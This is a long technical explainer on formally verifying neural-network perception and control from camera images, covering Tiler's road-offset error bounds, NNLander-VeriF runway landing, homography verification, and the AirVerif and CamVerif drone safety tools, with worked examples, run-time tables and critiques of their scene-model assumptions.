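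3. Compute the range of each pixel over the cell. These ranges form a box that contains every image from the cell.
4. Use a solver to find the range [l'_i, u'_i] of the network's output over the box.
5. Compute the error bound e_i = max(u'_i − l_i, u_i − l'_i).

For example, as the camera moves within the cell with offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 units and angles from 0 to 0.1 degrees, the ray of the pixel with p = −0.24 and q = 0.56 sweeps over road positions from X = 1.37 to X = 1.53. The centreline's edge lies in that range, so the pixel's brightness varies between about 151 and 160 on a scale of 0 to 255. A pixel that shows only sky or plain road doesn't change. The box therefore has width in a few pixels and none in the others, whereas a local robustness proof typically allows every pixel the same change. Tiler can find the range of X by evaluating the formula at only the four corners of the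 cell and up to two other points, where the ray runs straight across the road.

Suppose the solver finds that the network's offset estimate over this box lies between 9.7 and 10.6. The true offset lies between 10.0 and 10.1, so the network can overestimate it by at most 10.6 − 10.0 = 0.6 and underestimate it by at most 10.1 − 9.7 = 0.4. The error bound for the cell is the larger of the two, 0.6.

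The largest e_i over all cells bounds the network's error on every feasible image. Any such image comes from a state in some cell i, and the correct answer for that state is within [l_i, u_i]. The image is within the cell's box, so the network's output is within [l'_i, u'_i]. The output and the correct answer therefore differ by at most e_i.

For step 4, Yang and Rinard used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Consider an unstable ReLU with input z between L and U and output h. The program adds a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, with the constraints

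h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ U·b,  h ≤ z − L(1 − b)

These constraints force h = z when b = 1 and h = 0 when b = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. Any slack in the output range therefore comes from the box, not the analysis of the network. The solver may have to try many combinations of the 0–1 variables. To keep their number small, the program first uses interval arithmetic to find stable ReLUs, then computes tighter bounds only for the rest.

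### Error bounds on the simplified road

The network has two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, with roughly 6,000 ReLUs in total, compared with 13.5 million in the block locator. Yang and Rinard trained it on 130,000 images from the ray tracer, covering offsets up to 50 units and angles up to 70 degrees, a slightly wider range than they verified.

The figures below come from the 2022 revision of the paper, which keeps the 2019 road results and adds experiments. With cells of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, the grid has 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 cells. Each cell needs four optimisations, a minimum and a maximum for each of the two outputs. The solver took about 15 hours on 40 processors to complete all 3.84 million optimisations, or a little over half a second of processor time for each.

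| | Offset (units) | Angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Proved error bound, whole state space | 12.66 | 7.13 |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 | 4.08 |
| Proved error bound, best 99% of the state space | 2.65 | 3.69 |

At a scale of 5 cm per unit, the network's offset error never exceeds 63 cm, but it reaches 46 cm for at least one image. A car 1.8 m wide has 35 cm to spare on each side of a 2.5 m lane, so the network isn't accurate enough to steer by everywhere in the verified range. In 99% of the state space, however, the offset error is at most about 13 cm. Engineers can use the cell-by-cell bounds to find where the network is poor, then retrain it there or keep the robot away from those states.

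Sampled errors help show whether a large bound reflects large network errors or a loose proof. In 99% of the state space, the proved offset bound exceeds the sampled error by less than 1.41 units, and in most regions with large bounds, the network does make large errors.

Some of the remaining slack comes from step 5. Even for a perfect network, a cell 0.1 units wide gets an error bound of 0.1, because the subtraction ignores which true offset goes with which estimate. The rest comes from the boxes, which also contain images that the camera can't record, as in the example of the two pixels that always brighten together. Newer methods reduce the slack from the boxes by replacing fixed pixel ranges with linear bounds, which can preserve some of the connection between pixels. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes linear bounds for separate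 objects in a scene, combines them into bounds on the whole image, and uses those to bound the reachable states of CartPole and two similar tasks. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives linear bounds from a formula that links the camera's pose to each pixel value. It reports bounds up to 7% tighter than earlier work and a speed-up of up to 89%.

Smaller cells reduce both kinds of slack, but total solving time is lowest with cells of 0.2 units. Larger cells take longer despite being fewer, because many more ReLUs become unstable. With a tolerance of 2.65 units and 3.69 degrees, Yang and Rinard proved the network correct in only 13.5% of the state space using cells of 0.4, and in 85.2% using cells of 0.2. Cells of 0.05 raised this to 99.7% but took 45.5 hours. An adaptive grid reached the same 99.7% in 9.05 hours by starting with cells of 0.2 and splitting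 each cell that failed or took too long into four, down to a minimum size of 0.05. More than 80% of the state space passed at the first size, so most of the solving time could go to the rest.

The remaining 0.3% is unproven at this tolerance. A finer grid would verify some of it, but not all, because sampling had already found an offset error of 9.12 units, which is above the tolerance.

In a second study, a network classified a sign as a square, a triangle or a circle using distances measured by a lidar scanner with 1,024 laser beams. The noise in each distance follows a bell curve and has no upper limit, so no finite box can contain every possible scan. Yang and Rinard widened each beam's range by five standard deviations in both directions, which captures a whole scan with a probability above 99.9%. With the finer of two fixed grids, they proved the network correct in 98.6% of the state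 space, including every position where the sign is a triangle. In some of the remaining cells, the solver's counterexamples looked nothing like the sign, because the boxes include scans that no sign would produce.

If each scan has a 99.9% probability of falling inside its box, a robot that scans ten times a second could still produce a scan outside its box about every 100 seconds. The network may still classify that scan correctly, but the proof doesn't cover it.

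### What a known scene contributes

Tiler could compute the pixel ranges only because the lane width, paint brightness and camera height were fixed. If the lines could be anywhere on the road, X would no longer determine a pixel's brightness, and the box would have to allow almost any value. Because the scene is known, λ also gives the right answer for every state in a cell. A person can label 130,000 photographs but could not label the infinitely many states that a cell contains.

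The largest gain is a smaller search, because two state variables completely determine each image the camera can take. Dividing each variable into 128 bins gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. By comparison, an image with only 128 pixels, each either black or white, has 2^128 possible versions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need around 10^22 years. The road images have eight times as many pixels and 256 brightness levels, but a verifier can ignore nearly all of the possible versions because the camera cannot produce them.

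The bins can't be arbitrarily coarse. On the simplified road, 128 bins per variable would make each cell about 0.63 units by 0.94 degrees, and Tiler failed in most of the state space even with smaller cells of 0.4. The main run's 960,000 cells are a more realistic number, and that run still took less than a day.

This advantage shrinks with every variable that the state needs. At 128 bins each, a third variable brings the total to 2.1 million cells and a fourth to 268 million, so every additional moving object adds a lot of computation. Yang and Rinard expect their method to work well only when the state space has few dimensions. Some later work goes further for a stationary scene. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) certifies image-based estimates of a camera's full pose, which has six variables. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026)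 derives error bounds for a camera that looks at a known flat target. Its image model is based on the geometry of the camera and the target instead of learned from data.

Nobody can write down S for a public road, because a state would have to describe every pedestrian's clothing and posture, every vehicle, the weather, the roadworks and any debris. *Generate and Verify* gives the correct classification of pedestrians as an example of a property that no one can specify formally. Even with a complete description of the scene, someone would have to define which arrangements of matter count as a pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem with the Audi network, because their proof depends on a trained recogniser for right-hand bends.

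Engineers could still run Tiler on an empty, dry road with fresh markings, but the proof would stop applying once a car came into view. A warehouse operator has more control over the surroundings than any operator has on a public road, and can keep people out of an aisle, leave the lamps on and bolt the camera in place so that the cart stays within the conditions of the proof.

### If the scene model is wrong

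Such a specification assumes that the scene model is right. The error bound follows only if g(s) includes every image that the real camera could record in state s, and Tiler doesn't test this. In the road study the assumption holds automatically, because the same ray tracer defines g and produces the images. Yang and Rinard didn't test the network on photographs, so their results show that the method works but give no evidence about a real car. They end their lecture with the more general problem of how to obtain guarantees for a system in real-world operation.

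A small mismatch in the camera's position can produce an image that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose a mechanic mounts the camera 5 cm too high, at 21 units instead of 20. At an offset of 10 units and an angle of 0, the ray of the pixel in the earlier example now meets the road at X = 1.0 instead of 1.43. The pixel's brightness is then about 178, outside the computed range of 151 to 160. To cover such mismatches, the engineers could make the height a third state variable, which multiplies the number of cells, or widen the pixel ranges, which loosens the error bounds.

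But the assumption is specific enough that an inspector knows what to measure: the lanes, the camera's height and the brightness of the paint. Relying on a good score on held-out images also requires assuming that future images will resemble the test images, and there is no list of measurements for checking that.

The objection has more force when the camera model is itself a trained network. In *Generate and Verify*, a network generates 16 by 16 pixel images from a car's distance and angle to a lane line, and the proof of correctness holds only for those generated images. They scored 0.823 for similarity to the originals, on a standard scale where identical images score 1. This score doesn't measure whether the differences affect the distance estimate. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, make a similar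 criticism of safety guarantees that rest on rigid assumptions, such as a fixed limit on perception errors. They propose checking the perception model against data in the same procedure as the proof, and have tried this on a synthetic example and a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Experiments with a physical robot are needed to check whether a particular model matches a particular building.

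Tiler offers a partial check while the robot is running. It keeps all the boxes from step 3 and looks for one that contains the new image. If there is none, no state in S could have produced the image under the model, and Tiler flags it. Searching all 960,000 boxes took 1.04 seconds per image. A faster version uses the proved error bounds to narrow the search. If the network estimates an offset of 10 units and the image is feasible, the true offset must be within 12.66 units of 10. A similar limit applies to the angle. This leaves at most 3.8% of the cells to search and reduced the time to 0.04 seconds.

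Yang and Rinard tested this detector on 500 feasible images, 500 with random noise added to every pixel, and 500 from a road with wider lanes and a double centreline. The detector accepted every feasible image and flagged all the others. It also made no errors in an earlier test with 1,000 images of each kind. The new road in that test differed only in lane width, which was 60 units instead of 50.

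The noisy images were easy to catch because the upper half of a feasible image shows only sky, and all 512 pixels there must be exactly black. The detector would also flag practically every photograph from a real camera, since real pixels always contain some noise. A detector for a physical robot would need an observation process that includes this noise, which would widen the boxes and let more images from unfamiliar scenes fit inside them.

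An unflagged image may also lie in a box without being feasible. The bound on the network's output still applies to it, but the specification defines no right answer for it. Yang and Rinard think it reasonable to assume that, if the box is small, the right answer is close to those for the feasible images in the same box.

Some changes to the site can't trigger a flag. If a crew repaints all three lines 30 cm to the left, every image remains feasible, and the network correctly estimates the offset from the new centreline. But if a controller converts this offset into a position on the old site map, that position will be wrong by 30 cm.

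## Building camera geometry into the network for runway landing

Tiler reduces the images from a cell to one range per pixel, which loses the connections between pixels. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) preserve these connections by writing the camera as a neural network and placing it in front of the controller. The verifier then works on a single network whose inputs describe where the aircraft is. Their controller is an end-to-end network that steers an aircraft towards a runway, so the proof covers the whole closed loop.

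### From a runway corner to a pixel

The observation process is a pinhole camera, an idealised camera in which all light passes through a single point. Take a point that is X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead. It appears in the image at column u and row v:

u = u0 + ρf · X/Z,  v = v0 + ρf · Y/Z

Here f is the focal length, ρ is the number of pixels per millimetre of sensor, and (u0, v0) is the centre of the image. Dividing by Z makes distant objects appear smaller.

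The runway is 40 m wide and 3,000 m long, the images measure 16 by 16 pixels, and the focal length is 400 mm. Suppose the sensor is 32 mm wide, so that ρ = 0.5 pixels per mm and ρf = 200 pixels. An aircraft flies level along the centreline, 30 m above the ground and 1,000 m before the runway. The near right corner has X = 20, Y = 30 and Z = 1,000, so it appears at u = 8 + 200 × 0.02 = 12 and v = 8 + 200 × 0.03 = 14. The far right corner is 4,000 m ahead and appears at (9, 9.5). The runway's right edge appears as the straight line between these two points.

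If the aircraft pitches, X, Y and Z have to be measured along the tilted camera's axes. In this example, lowering the nose by one degree moves the whole runway up in the image by about 3.5 pixels.

### A camera made of ReLUs

A ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions, so it can't divide by Z exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid this problem by describing the aircraft's state with the pixel coordinates of the runway's corners instead of metres and degrees. The division then happens outside the network, during the conversion to pixel coordinates. The network only has to compute which pixels the runway's edges pass through.

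It does so by testing whether an edge crosses any of a pixel's four sides. For example, the right edge runs from (12, 14) to (9, 9.5), and the upper side of one pixel runs from A = (10, 12) to B = (11, 12). They cross if the two ends of the runway edge lie on opposite sides of the line through A and B, and A and B lie on opposite sides of the runway edge. A formula gives each of these four points a number whose sign shows which side the point is on. The numbers are 2 and −2.5 for the ends of the runway edge, and −3 and 1.5 for A and B. The signs differ in both pairs, so the edge crosses this pixel.

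ReLUs can compare signs because two numbers a and b have opposite signs exactly when |a| + |b| is larger than |a + b|, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For the first pair, 2 and −2.5, |a| + |b| is 4.5 and |a + b| is 0.5. The whole test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, or 34,816 for both edges in a 16 by 16 image. The controller has only 256 ReLUs, in two layers of 128.

Joining the two networks turns a question about flight into a standard query about whether the output stays within a given range for every input in this cell. An ordinary verifier can answer it without special handling for the part of the network that models the camera.

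The network matches a real camera less exactly than Santa Cruz and Shoukry claim. Their ideal camera switches each pixel from 0 to 1, but a ReLU network has no jumps, so its output rises gradually as an edge moves into a pixel. Their printed formulas also add the aircraft's position after rotating for pitch. As a result, the near end of the runway stays at the same pixel when the nose tilts, although in a real camera it would move. The flight equations treat the same numbers as altitude and distance along the runway, so the camera and aircraft models in the proof are not quite consistent. Comparing a few images with those from an independent renderer would expose this kind of mistake.

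### Which commands are safe?

In the flight model, the aircraft moves at a constant 25 metres per second in the direction of its pitch, and the controller sets how fast the pitch changes. There is no wind. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe the state with three image coordinates, each from 0 to 16, and divide this space into 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. Cells that are the same size in the image cover very different distances in the world. With the assumed sensor, the near right corner is 4,000/Z pixels from the centre column, where Z is the distance in metres. An offset of 1 to 2 pixels therefore corresponds to distances of 2,000 to 4,000 m, while an offset of 4 to 5 pixels corresponds to only 800 to 1,000 m.

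The proof works backwards from the property:

1. Choose a tolerance μ for how much the controller's command may vary within a cell, compared with its command at the cell's centre.
2. Compute where the aircraft goes from the centre of each cell, and add a margin for the other starting points and for commands that differ by up to μ.
3. Draw an arrow from each cell to every cell the aircraft could reach in one step.
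4. Use a solver to check whether any path along the arrows violates the property.
5. Increase μ and repeat, to find how much variation the property can withstand.
6. Use a network verifier to check that the command really stays within this tolerance in every cell.

This order avoids computing the command's largest variation, which existing methods bound only loosely. The verifier only has to confirm that the variation stays below a known limit.

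The method accepts both safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens), such as the aircraft eventually reaching zero altitude with zero pitch. The experiment, however, checked only that the aircraft avoids one unsafe region, at a distance of 800 m, an altitude of 200 m and a pitch of 1 radian (57 degrees). An aircraft that flew away from the runway could also satisfy this property. The solver checked 20 steps ahead, which is two seconds or 50 m of flight, whereas the simulated landing took about 1,000 steps.

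The time to build and check the graph rose from 2,000 seconds at μ = 0.1 to 7,000 seconds at the final value, μ = 1.1. The network verifier needed an average of 76 seconds per cell, so checking all 4,096 cells one after another would take about 86 hours. Santa Cruz and Shoukry conclude that the network is safe, but they don't state what share of the cells they proved. They show run times for 100 random cells and for cells 1 to 500, together less than 15% of the total.

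The camera network grows with the number of pixels. At 640 by 480, it would need about 21 million ReLUs for each runway edge.

### A runway among other objects

*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) applies the same camera model to images that also contain other objects. For each cell, a geometric filter computes which pixels the runway's edges could light up and blanks out all the others. It then tests whether the remaining pixels form lines at angles that are possible in that cell. The matching cell gives the aircraft's position to within a known bound. A trained network also estimates the position, and if its estimate disagrees with the matching cell, the system uses the centre of the cell instead. The network can remain unverified because the guarantee comes from the filter.

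They tried this with a physical event camera, which records changes in brightness and so mostly shows outlines. The target was a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. Preparing 27 cells took about nine hours on a laptop processor. Together, the cells covered 20 cm of height, 20 cm of distance and 0.2 radians of pitch. If the target represents a runway 40 m wide, the height and distance ranges each represent 40 m. The camera recorded 1,320 images, but the paper reports errors for only two, both within the bound.

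The guarantee assumes that no other object looks like a runway and that nothing else activates pixels near the runway's edges. A dark tyre mark across one edge could violate the second assumption.

### Scenes with several moving parts

The landing model moves the whole scene at once, which is enough for a runway but not for a robot arm whose parts turn separately. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* therefore gives each object its own picture, a mask showing which pixels it covers, and a rule that converts the state into a movement. In Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm, the first link's picture rotates about a fixed point. The second link's picture rotates by its own angle and shifts with the end of the first link.

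The program then puts the objects back together. For one object with brightness Y1 in front of a background with brightness Y0, a pixel has the value

Y = (1 − α)Y0 + αY1

where α is the fraction of the pixel that the object covers. If the background is 1, the object is 0.2 and α lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the pixel lies between 0.52 and 0.76. With more objects, the program applies this from back to front. It expresses α and the brightness as linear bounds in the movement, then passes these through the blending formula and the controller to bound the next state.

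The researchers tested this on CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum, in which a motor swings up a single rod. They trained a six-layer controller for each task and image size. Bounding the colour images for one step took the following times, in seconds:

| Image size in pixels | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
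| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

Increasing the resolution from 10 by 10 to 100 by 100 pixels multiplies the number of pixels by 100, but the time by only 7 to 36.

In all three tasks, the computed reachable sets stayed useful for several steps. They widened over time, most in the angle of Acrobot's second link. The bounds were also looser with larger images, though this may be partly because each image size had its own controller. These experiments measure how tight the reachable sets are, but they don't show that any of the controllers completes its task from a whole region of starting states.

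### Starting from a photograph

Two lines are a very sparse picture of a runway, and even the separate objects in Acrobot are plain shapes. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* starts from an ordinary photograph instead, so the surface can have any texture, provided that it is flat. When a camera moves, a flat surface in the new image relates to the same surface in the old one by a homography, a map that takes straight lines to straight lines. The map is a 3 × 3 matrix

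H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹

where K contains the focal length and image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and shift, and n and d give the surface's direction and distance. For each pixel of the new image, the program uses the inverse of H to find the matching point in the photograph and takes an average of the four pixels around it. When the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, for example, the pixel at the centre takes its value from a point f · tan ψ pixels away.

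As the camera turns, a pixel's brightness follows an irregular curve. The verifier needs straight lines that stay above and below this curve. The program first fits a lower line to a few sampled angles, but the curve could still dip below the line between samples. A Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change, bounds the size of the dip. Suppose the line is 0.01 above the curve at one sample and 0.02 above it at the next, one degree away, and this gap changes by at most 0.05 per degree. Then the gap between these samples is at most (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05)/2 = 0.04, so lowering the line by 0.04 makes it a valid lower bound there. If this makes the bound too loose, the program samples more angles.

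The researchers tested small public benchmark networks that recognise handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs, using 100 images for each. The percentages below are the images for which they proved that the answer stays correct throughout the range:

| Camera movement | Range | Digits | Objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
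| Yaw (turning sideways) | 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The digit figures come from a network with two layers of 256 neurons. With six layers, the rate for yaw fell from 25% to 7%. The rate also depends heavily on the range of angles, and the two-layer network reached 76% for turns of up to 1 degree but zero for turns of up to 10 degrees. For the traffic signs, 178 of the 600 checks ran out of time, so zero doesn't mean that the network fails on every sign.

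They also trained a network to detect whether a runway is visible in a 32 by 32 image. Of the test images it classified correctly, they could certify only 16% for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The result for shifts is very poor, since moving 10 cm sideways changes the direction to a runway 1,000 m away by less than 0.01 degrees. They had not trained the network for robustness, and certified training might help. The conference abstract calls the work the first formal verification of a vision-based landing system under 3D perturbations, but the network only detects whether a runway is visible and doesn't steer anything.

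NNLander-VeriF checks every position in a cell, using a simplified picture of the runway, whereas a homography proof covers only small movements around the place where someone took the photograph. A person must still supply the right answer for the homography proof. When the camera turns, part of the new view lies outside the old photograph, so the program has to fill it in, for instance with black or a mirrored copy of the edge. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees, the choice of fill changed the certified rate for everyday objects from 34% to 42%.

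### What exact geometry requires

All of these methods need accurate measurements of the camera. If the focal length is wrong by 1%, a point 300 pixels from the centre of the image is off by 3 pixels. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* also requires its flat targets, such as signs and runway markings, to have a known shape and stay fully in view. The image may differ from the ideal one by no more than a fixed amount of noise. If a target is symmetric, the designers must also exclude orientations that look the same, such as quarter turns of a plain square.

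A painted marker on a warehouse floor can meet these conditions, but lighting is harder to control. A noise budget can allow for a few wrong pixels, but probably not for a shadow that covers half the marker. A homography correctly predicts how a shadow on the floor will look from a new camera position, because the shadow lies in the same plane as the marker, but a photograph taken at noon doesn't show where that shadow will fall in the evening. Glare is worse, because a reflection slides across a shiny floor as the camera moves, and the homography is only correct for things that stay fixed to the floor.

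Objects that stand up from the floor also break the flat-surface assumption, since they hide different parts of the floor from different camera positions. Blending can represent one known object in front of another, but someone has to list every object in advance. A room full of furniture needs a model of the whole 3D scene.

Landing systems can also combine a network with other processing steps. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a network that proposes several possible runways with their key points, a selection step that picks the one with the highest confidence, and a further step that computes the aircraft's attitude relative to it. The selection step can turn a tiny change in the image into a large error. If a taxiway scores 0.80 and the runway 0.81, a slight camera movement can reverse their order, and the system then computes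 the aircraft's attitude relative to the taxiway. *LARD 2.0* (2026) notes that researchers typically develop landing systems on proprietary data or images from a single simulator, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what conditions the data covers.

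## Bounding every image a drone can see in a modelled 3D scene

The camera's position determines which objects in a street or warehouse hide others. Graphics programs represent such a place as a mesh, a collection of flat triangles whose corners have known positions and colours. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a mesh to model what a drone's camera sees as the drone follows a road past trees. They want to prove that every flight from a given starting region reaches a target region without touching a triangle.

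The state is the drone's position, given by three coordinates. The camera records colour images of 49 by 49 pixels, and a network classifies each one as "left", "straight" or "right". Other researchers had already used this network to fly a real quadcopter. In the model, each command moves the drone a fixed distance, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side. The drone has no size or momentum and never turns, so the camera always faces the same way.

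### Regions with identical images

The renderer in this model moves each corner of a triangle to the nearest pixel boundary on its upper left before colouring the triangle in. If the drone moves so little that every corner stays in the same pixel, the image doesn't change. An image-invariant region is a set of positions from which the camera records identical images.

Take a corner at sideways position X and distance Z ahead of a camera at sideways position x. It lies in pixel column

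a = ⌊ f(X − x) / (wZ) ⌋

where f is the focal length, w is the width of a pixel on the sensor, and the brackets mean rounding down. The corner stays in column a as long as

X − (a + 1)wZ/f < x ≤ X − a·wZ/f

The drone's camera has a focal length f of 35 mm and a pixel width w of about 0.51 mm, so a corner 10 m away stays in the same pixel column while the drone moves sideways through a range of 14.6 cm. Similar conditions apply to the rows, to every other corner in view, and to the points where a triangle's edge leaves the picture. The drone positions that satisfy all these conditions form an image-invariant region.

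The network receives the same image everywhere in such a region, so it computes the same command. The verifier can therefore render one image, run the network once and use the result for the whole region. It never has to bound the network's output, so the network can be a black box of any size.

Habeeb and colleagues built this into a tool called AirVerif. It divides the starting region into image-invariant regions and moves each one according to its command. If the volume that a region sweeps through touches a triangle, the drone can crash. Otherwise, AirVerif divides the new region and repeats the process until every region has reached the target. The method is exact for the model, since it returns "safe" if every flight is safe and "unsafe" otherwise.

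The number of regions grows rapidly as scenes become more detailed. Suppose all corners are 10 m away and scattered at random, and the starting region is 1 cm wide and 1 cm high. About 7% of the corners then change column somewhere in the region, and about 9% change row. With 100 corners, that makes about 7 cuts in one direction and 9 in the other, or 8 × 10 = 80 regions. With 10,000 corners, there are about 630,000 regions. Even a corner hidden behind a tree adds cuts, because the conditions apply to every corner in the camera's field of view. AirVerif then has to divide each region again after every step.

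A second version of the algorithm reduces the work by grouping regions with the same command and moving the smallest convex shape that contains each group. This shape can include positions outside the original regions, so when it hits a triangle, AirVerif traces the collision back to check whether a real starting position leads to it.

Habeeb and colleagues tested both versions on 18 combinations of scene and starting region, of which 11 were safe. The scenes had 36 to 786 triangle edges each. Within 30 minutes, the basic version found collisions in all 7 unsafe cases but proved safety in only 2 of the safe ones. The grouping version determined whether each of the 18 was safe, taking up to about 45 minutes per case. In the largest scene, though, it could prove safety only for a starting region of a quarter of a cubic centimetre.

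The regions also help with falsification. In seven cases with few collisions, random simulation found none in 30 minutes, while a search that moved whole regions found the first collision within 12 minutes in every case. Random simulation did better in two scenes with many collisions, where it found the first within a second and found more overall.

### One range of colours per pixel

Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, use an interval image to cover every view from a region without listing each one. The interval image stores a range of red, green and blue values for each pixel. Tiler computed similar ranges for a flat road, but an interval image can represent any mesh, including objects that hide one another.

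Suppose a dark tree trunk stands 10 m ahead against a bright sky, and each pixel covers 10 cm at that distance. The trunk's right edge is at X = 50.4 cm, and the drone's position x can be anywhere from 0 to 1 cm. The edge lies in column ⌊(50.4 − x)/10⌋, which is 5 for x up to 0.4 and 4 for larger x. The renderer draws the edge at the left side of this column, so the pixel in column 4 shows the trunk for x up to 0.4 and the sky for larger x. If the trunk has brightness 50 and the sky 200, this pixel gets the range [50, 200]. The edge's movement doesn't change any other pixel in the row.

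In a full scene, the new tool, CamVerif, computes a colour range and a depth range for each triangle separately. This keeps the number of image-invariant regions small, because the cuts from different triangles don't combine. CamVerif then merges these ranges pixel by pixel and drops any triangle that is certainly behind another. For example, if a post 5 m away covers the pixel from every position in the region, the trunk at 10 m can't be visible there. But if the post covers the pixel from only some positions, CamVerif has to include the colours of the post, the trunk and the sky.

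CamVerif then bounds the network's output by using α,β-CROWN to check, for each of the three commands, whether any image within the ranges could produce it. Suppose a toy network commands "left" when the pixel's brightness is within 30 of 125, and "straight" otherwise. The rendered pixel is always 50 or 200, so the drone always flies straight. But the range [50, 200] also contains 125, so the verifier reports that both "left" and "straight" are possible.

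CamVerif now moves the whole starting region once for each possible command and repeats the process from each new region, producing a tree of regions. If no branch touches a triangle before it reaches the target, every flight is safe.

Suppose instead that the "left" branch runs into a tree. CamVerif traces the collision back to the starting positions that would lead to it and computes a new interval image for only those positions. If both commands still seem possible, it divides the positions into smaller pieces. In the example, the pixel is always 200 from 0.5 to 1 cm, so "left" is impossible there. The piece from 0 to 0.5 cm still contains the switch at 0.4 cm, so its range is again [50, 200]. However often CamVerif halves this piece, one part will contain the switch, so after a set number of rounds it divides what remains into image-invariant regions. This splits the piece at exactly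 0.4 cm. The controller commands "straight" on both sides, so CamVerif discards the collision as spurious.

### Run times and verdicts

Habeeb and colleagues compared the two tools on the drone and on a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line on the floor. They trained the robot's network on rendered images of the warehouse, which they labelled by hand. The London scenes come from OpenStreetMap data. These are nine of the 33 cases:

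| Scene | Edges | Distance to target | AirVerif | CamVerif | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 min | 3.4 min | Safe |
| Road 2 | 39 | 10.5 m | 2.1 min | 3.2 h | Safe |
| Road 7 | 636 | 10.5 m | 28 min | 4.8 h | Safe |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | No result | 48 min | Safe |
| Warehouse 1 | 8,844 | 10.5 m | No result | 1.2 h | Safe |
| Warehouse 5 | 50,376 | 10.5 m | No result | 36 h | Safe |
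| London 1 | 68,400 | 10.5 m | No result | 82 h | Safe |
| London 2 | 95,850 | 10.5 m | No result | 76 h | Safe |
| Warehouse 5 | 50,376 | 25.5 m | No result | Stopped after 20 h | Undecided |

CamVerif reached a verdict in 28 cases and AirVerif in 15, all with at most 636 edges. In the Buildings scene, AirVerif took over nine hours to find 22 image-invariant regions, which didn't fill the starting region. CamVerif computed the interval image for the same region in three minutes. AirVerif can still be much faster in simple scenes. On Road 2, CamVerif had to examine 240 smaller pieces to rule out spurious collisions.

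The five undecided cases all had targets 25.5 m away. Habeeb and colleagues expect CamVerif to prove these cases safe given enough time, but their theorem only guarantees that it will eventually reach the correct verdict, which could be "unsafe".

These proofs start from very small regions, usually a cube with sides of 1 cm. On Road 2, CamVerif proved the drone safe from such a cube but found a collision when the cube was 3 cm wide. Covering an opening 1 m wide and 1 m high with a single layer of 1 cm cubes would take 10,000 cubes. Checking them one after another would take about 24 days at the speed of the Road 1 proof, and about 94 years at the speed of the London 1 proof.

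A "safe" verdict may also provide little information about the network. In London 1, CamVerif couldn't rule out any of the three commands in any of the 403 regions it examined, yet it found no collision. The drone would therefore have been safe there with any network, even one that chose commands at random.

The modelled drone also seems to record images much less often than the real one. On Road 1, CamVerif covered 10.5 m with a single chain of 12 regions, or about 0.9 m per step. The real quadcopter's camera records an image about every 33 milliseconds, so a drone would have to fly at about 95 km/h to cover 0.9 m between images. At 1 m/s, the same flight would take over 300 steps.

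A retrained network normally needs a new proof. Habeeb's thesis, *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, studies how to transfer the old proof instead. The method bounds how far the two networks' outputs can differ on the same input, and from this how far the two closed-loop systems can diverge. The thesis demonstrates the method on a rocket landing system. It would be harder to use on a controller that chooses among three fixed commands, since a tiny difference in the network's scores can change "straight" to "left".

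### Scenes built from photographs

To build a mesh, someone has to model every object or convert a scan into triangles. Gaussian splatting, which Araya-Martinez and colleagues used to scan industrial parts, avoids this work. An engineer could walk through a warehouse with a camera and get a model that looks almost like the real place.

The blobs that make up such a model are called Gaussians. Each has a centre, a colour and an opacity o between 0 and 1. A covariance matrix (a small table of numbers) describes its size, how stretched it is and in which direction. During training, a program renders the blobs from the position where each photograph was taken and compares the result with the photograph. It then adjusts the blobs slightly to reduce the difference, much as training adjusts a network's parameters.

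To render an image, the program projects each blob onto the image plane, where it becomes a soft ellipse with centre m and a 2 × 2 covariance matrix Σ. The blob covers the pixel at u with strength

a = o · exp(−½ (u − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − m))

This equals o at the centre and fades towards the edge. The program then sorts the blobs by distance and blends them:

pixel colour = Σᵢ aᵢ cᵢ ∏ⱼ (1 − aⱼ)

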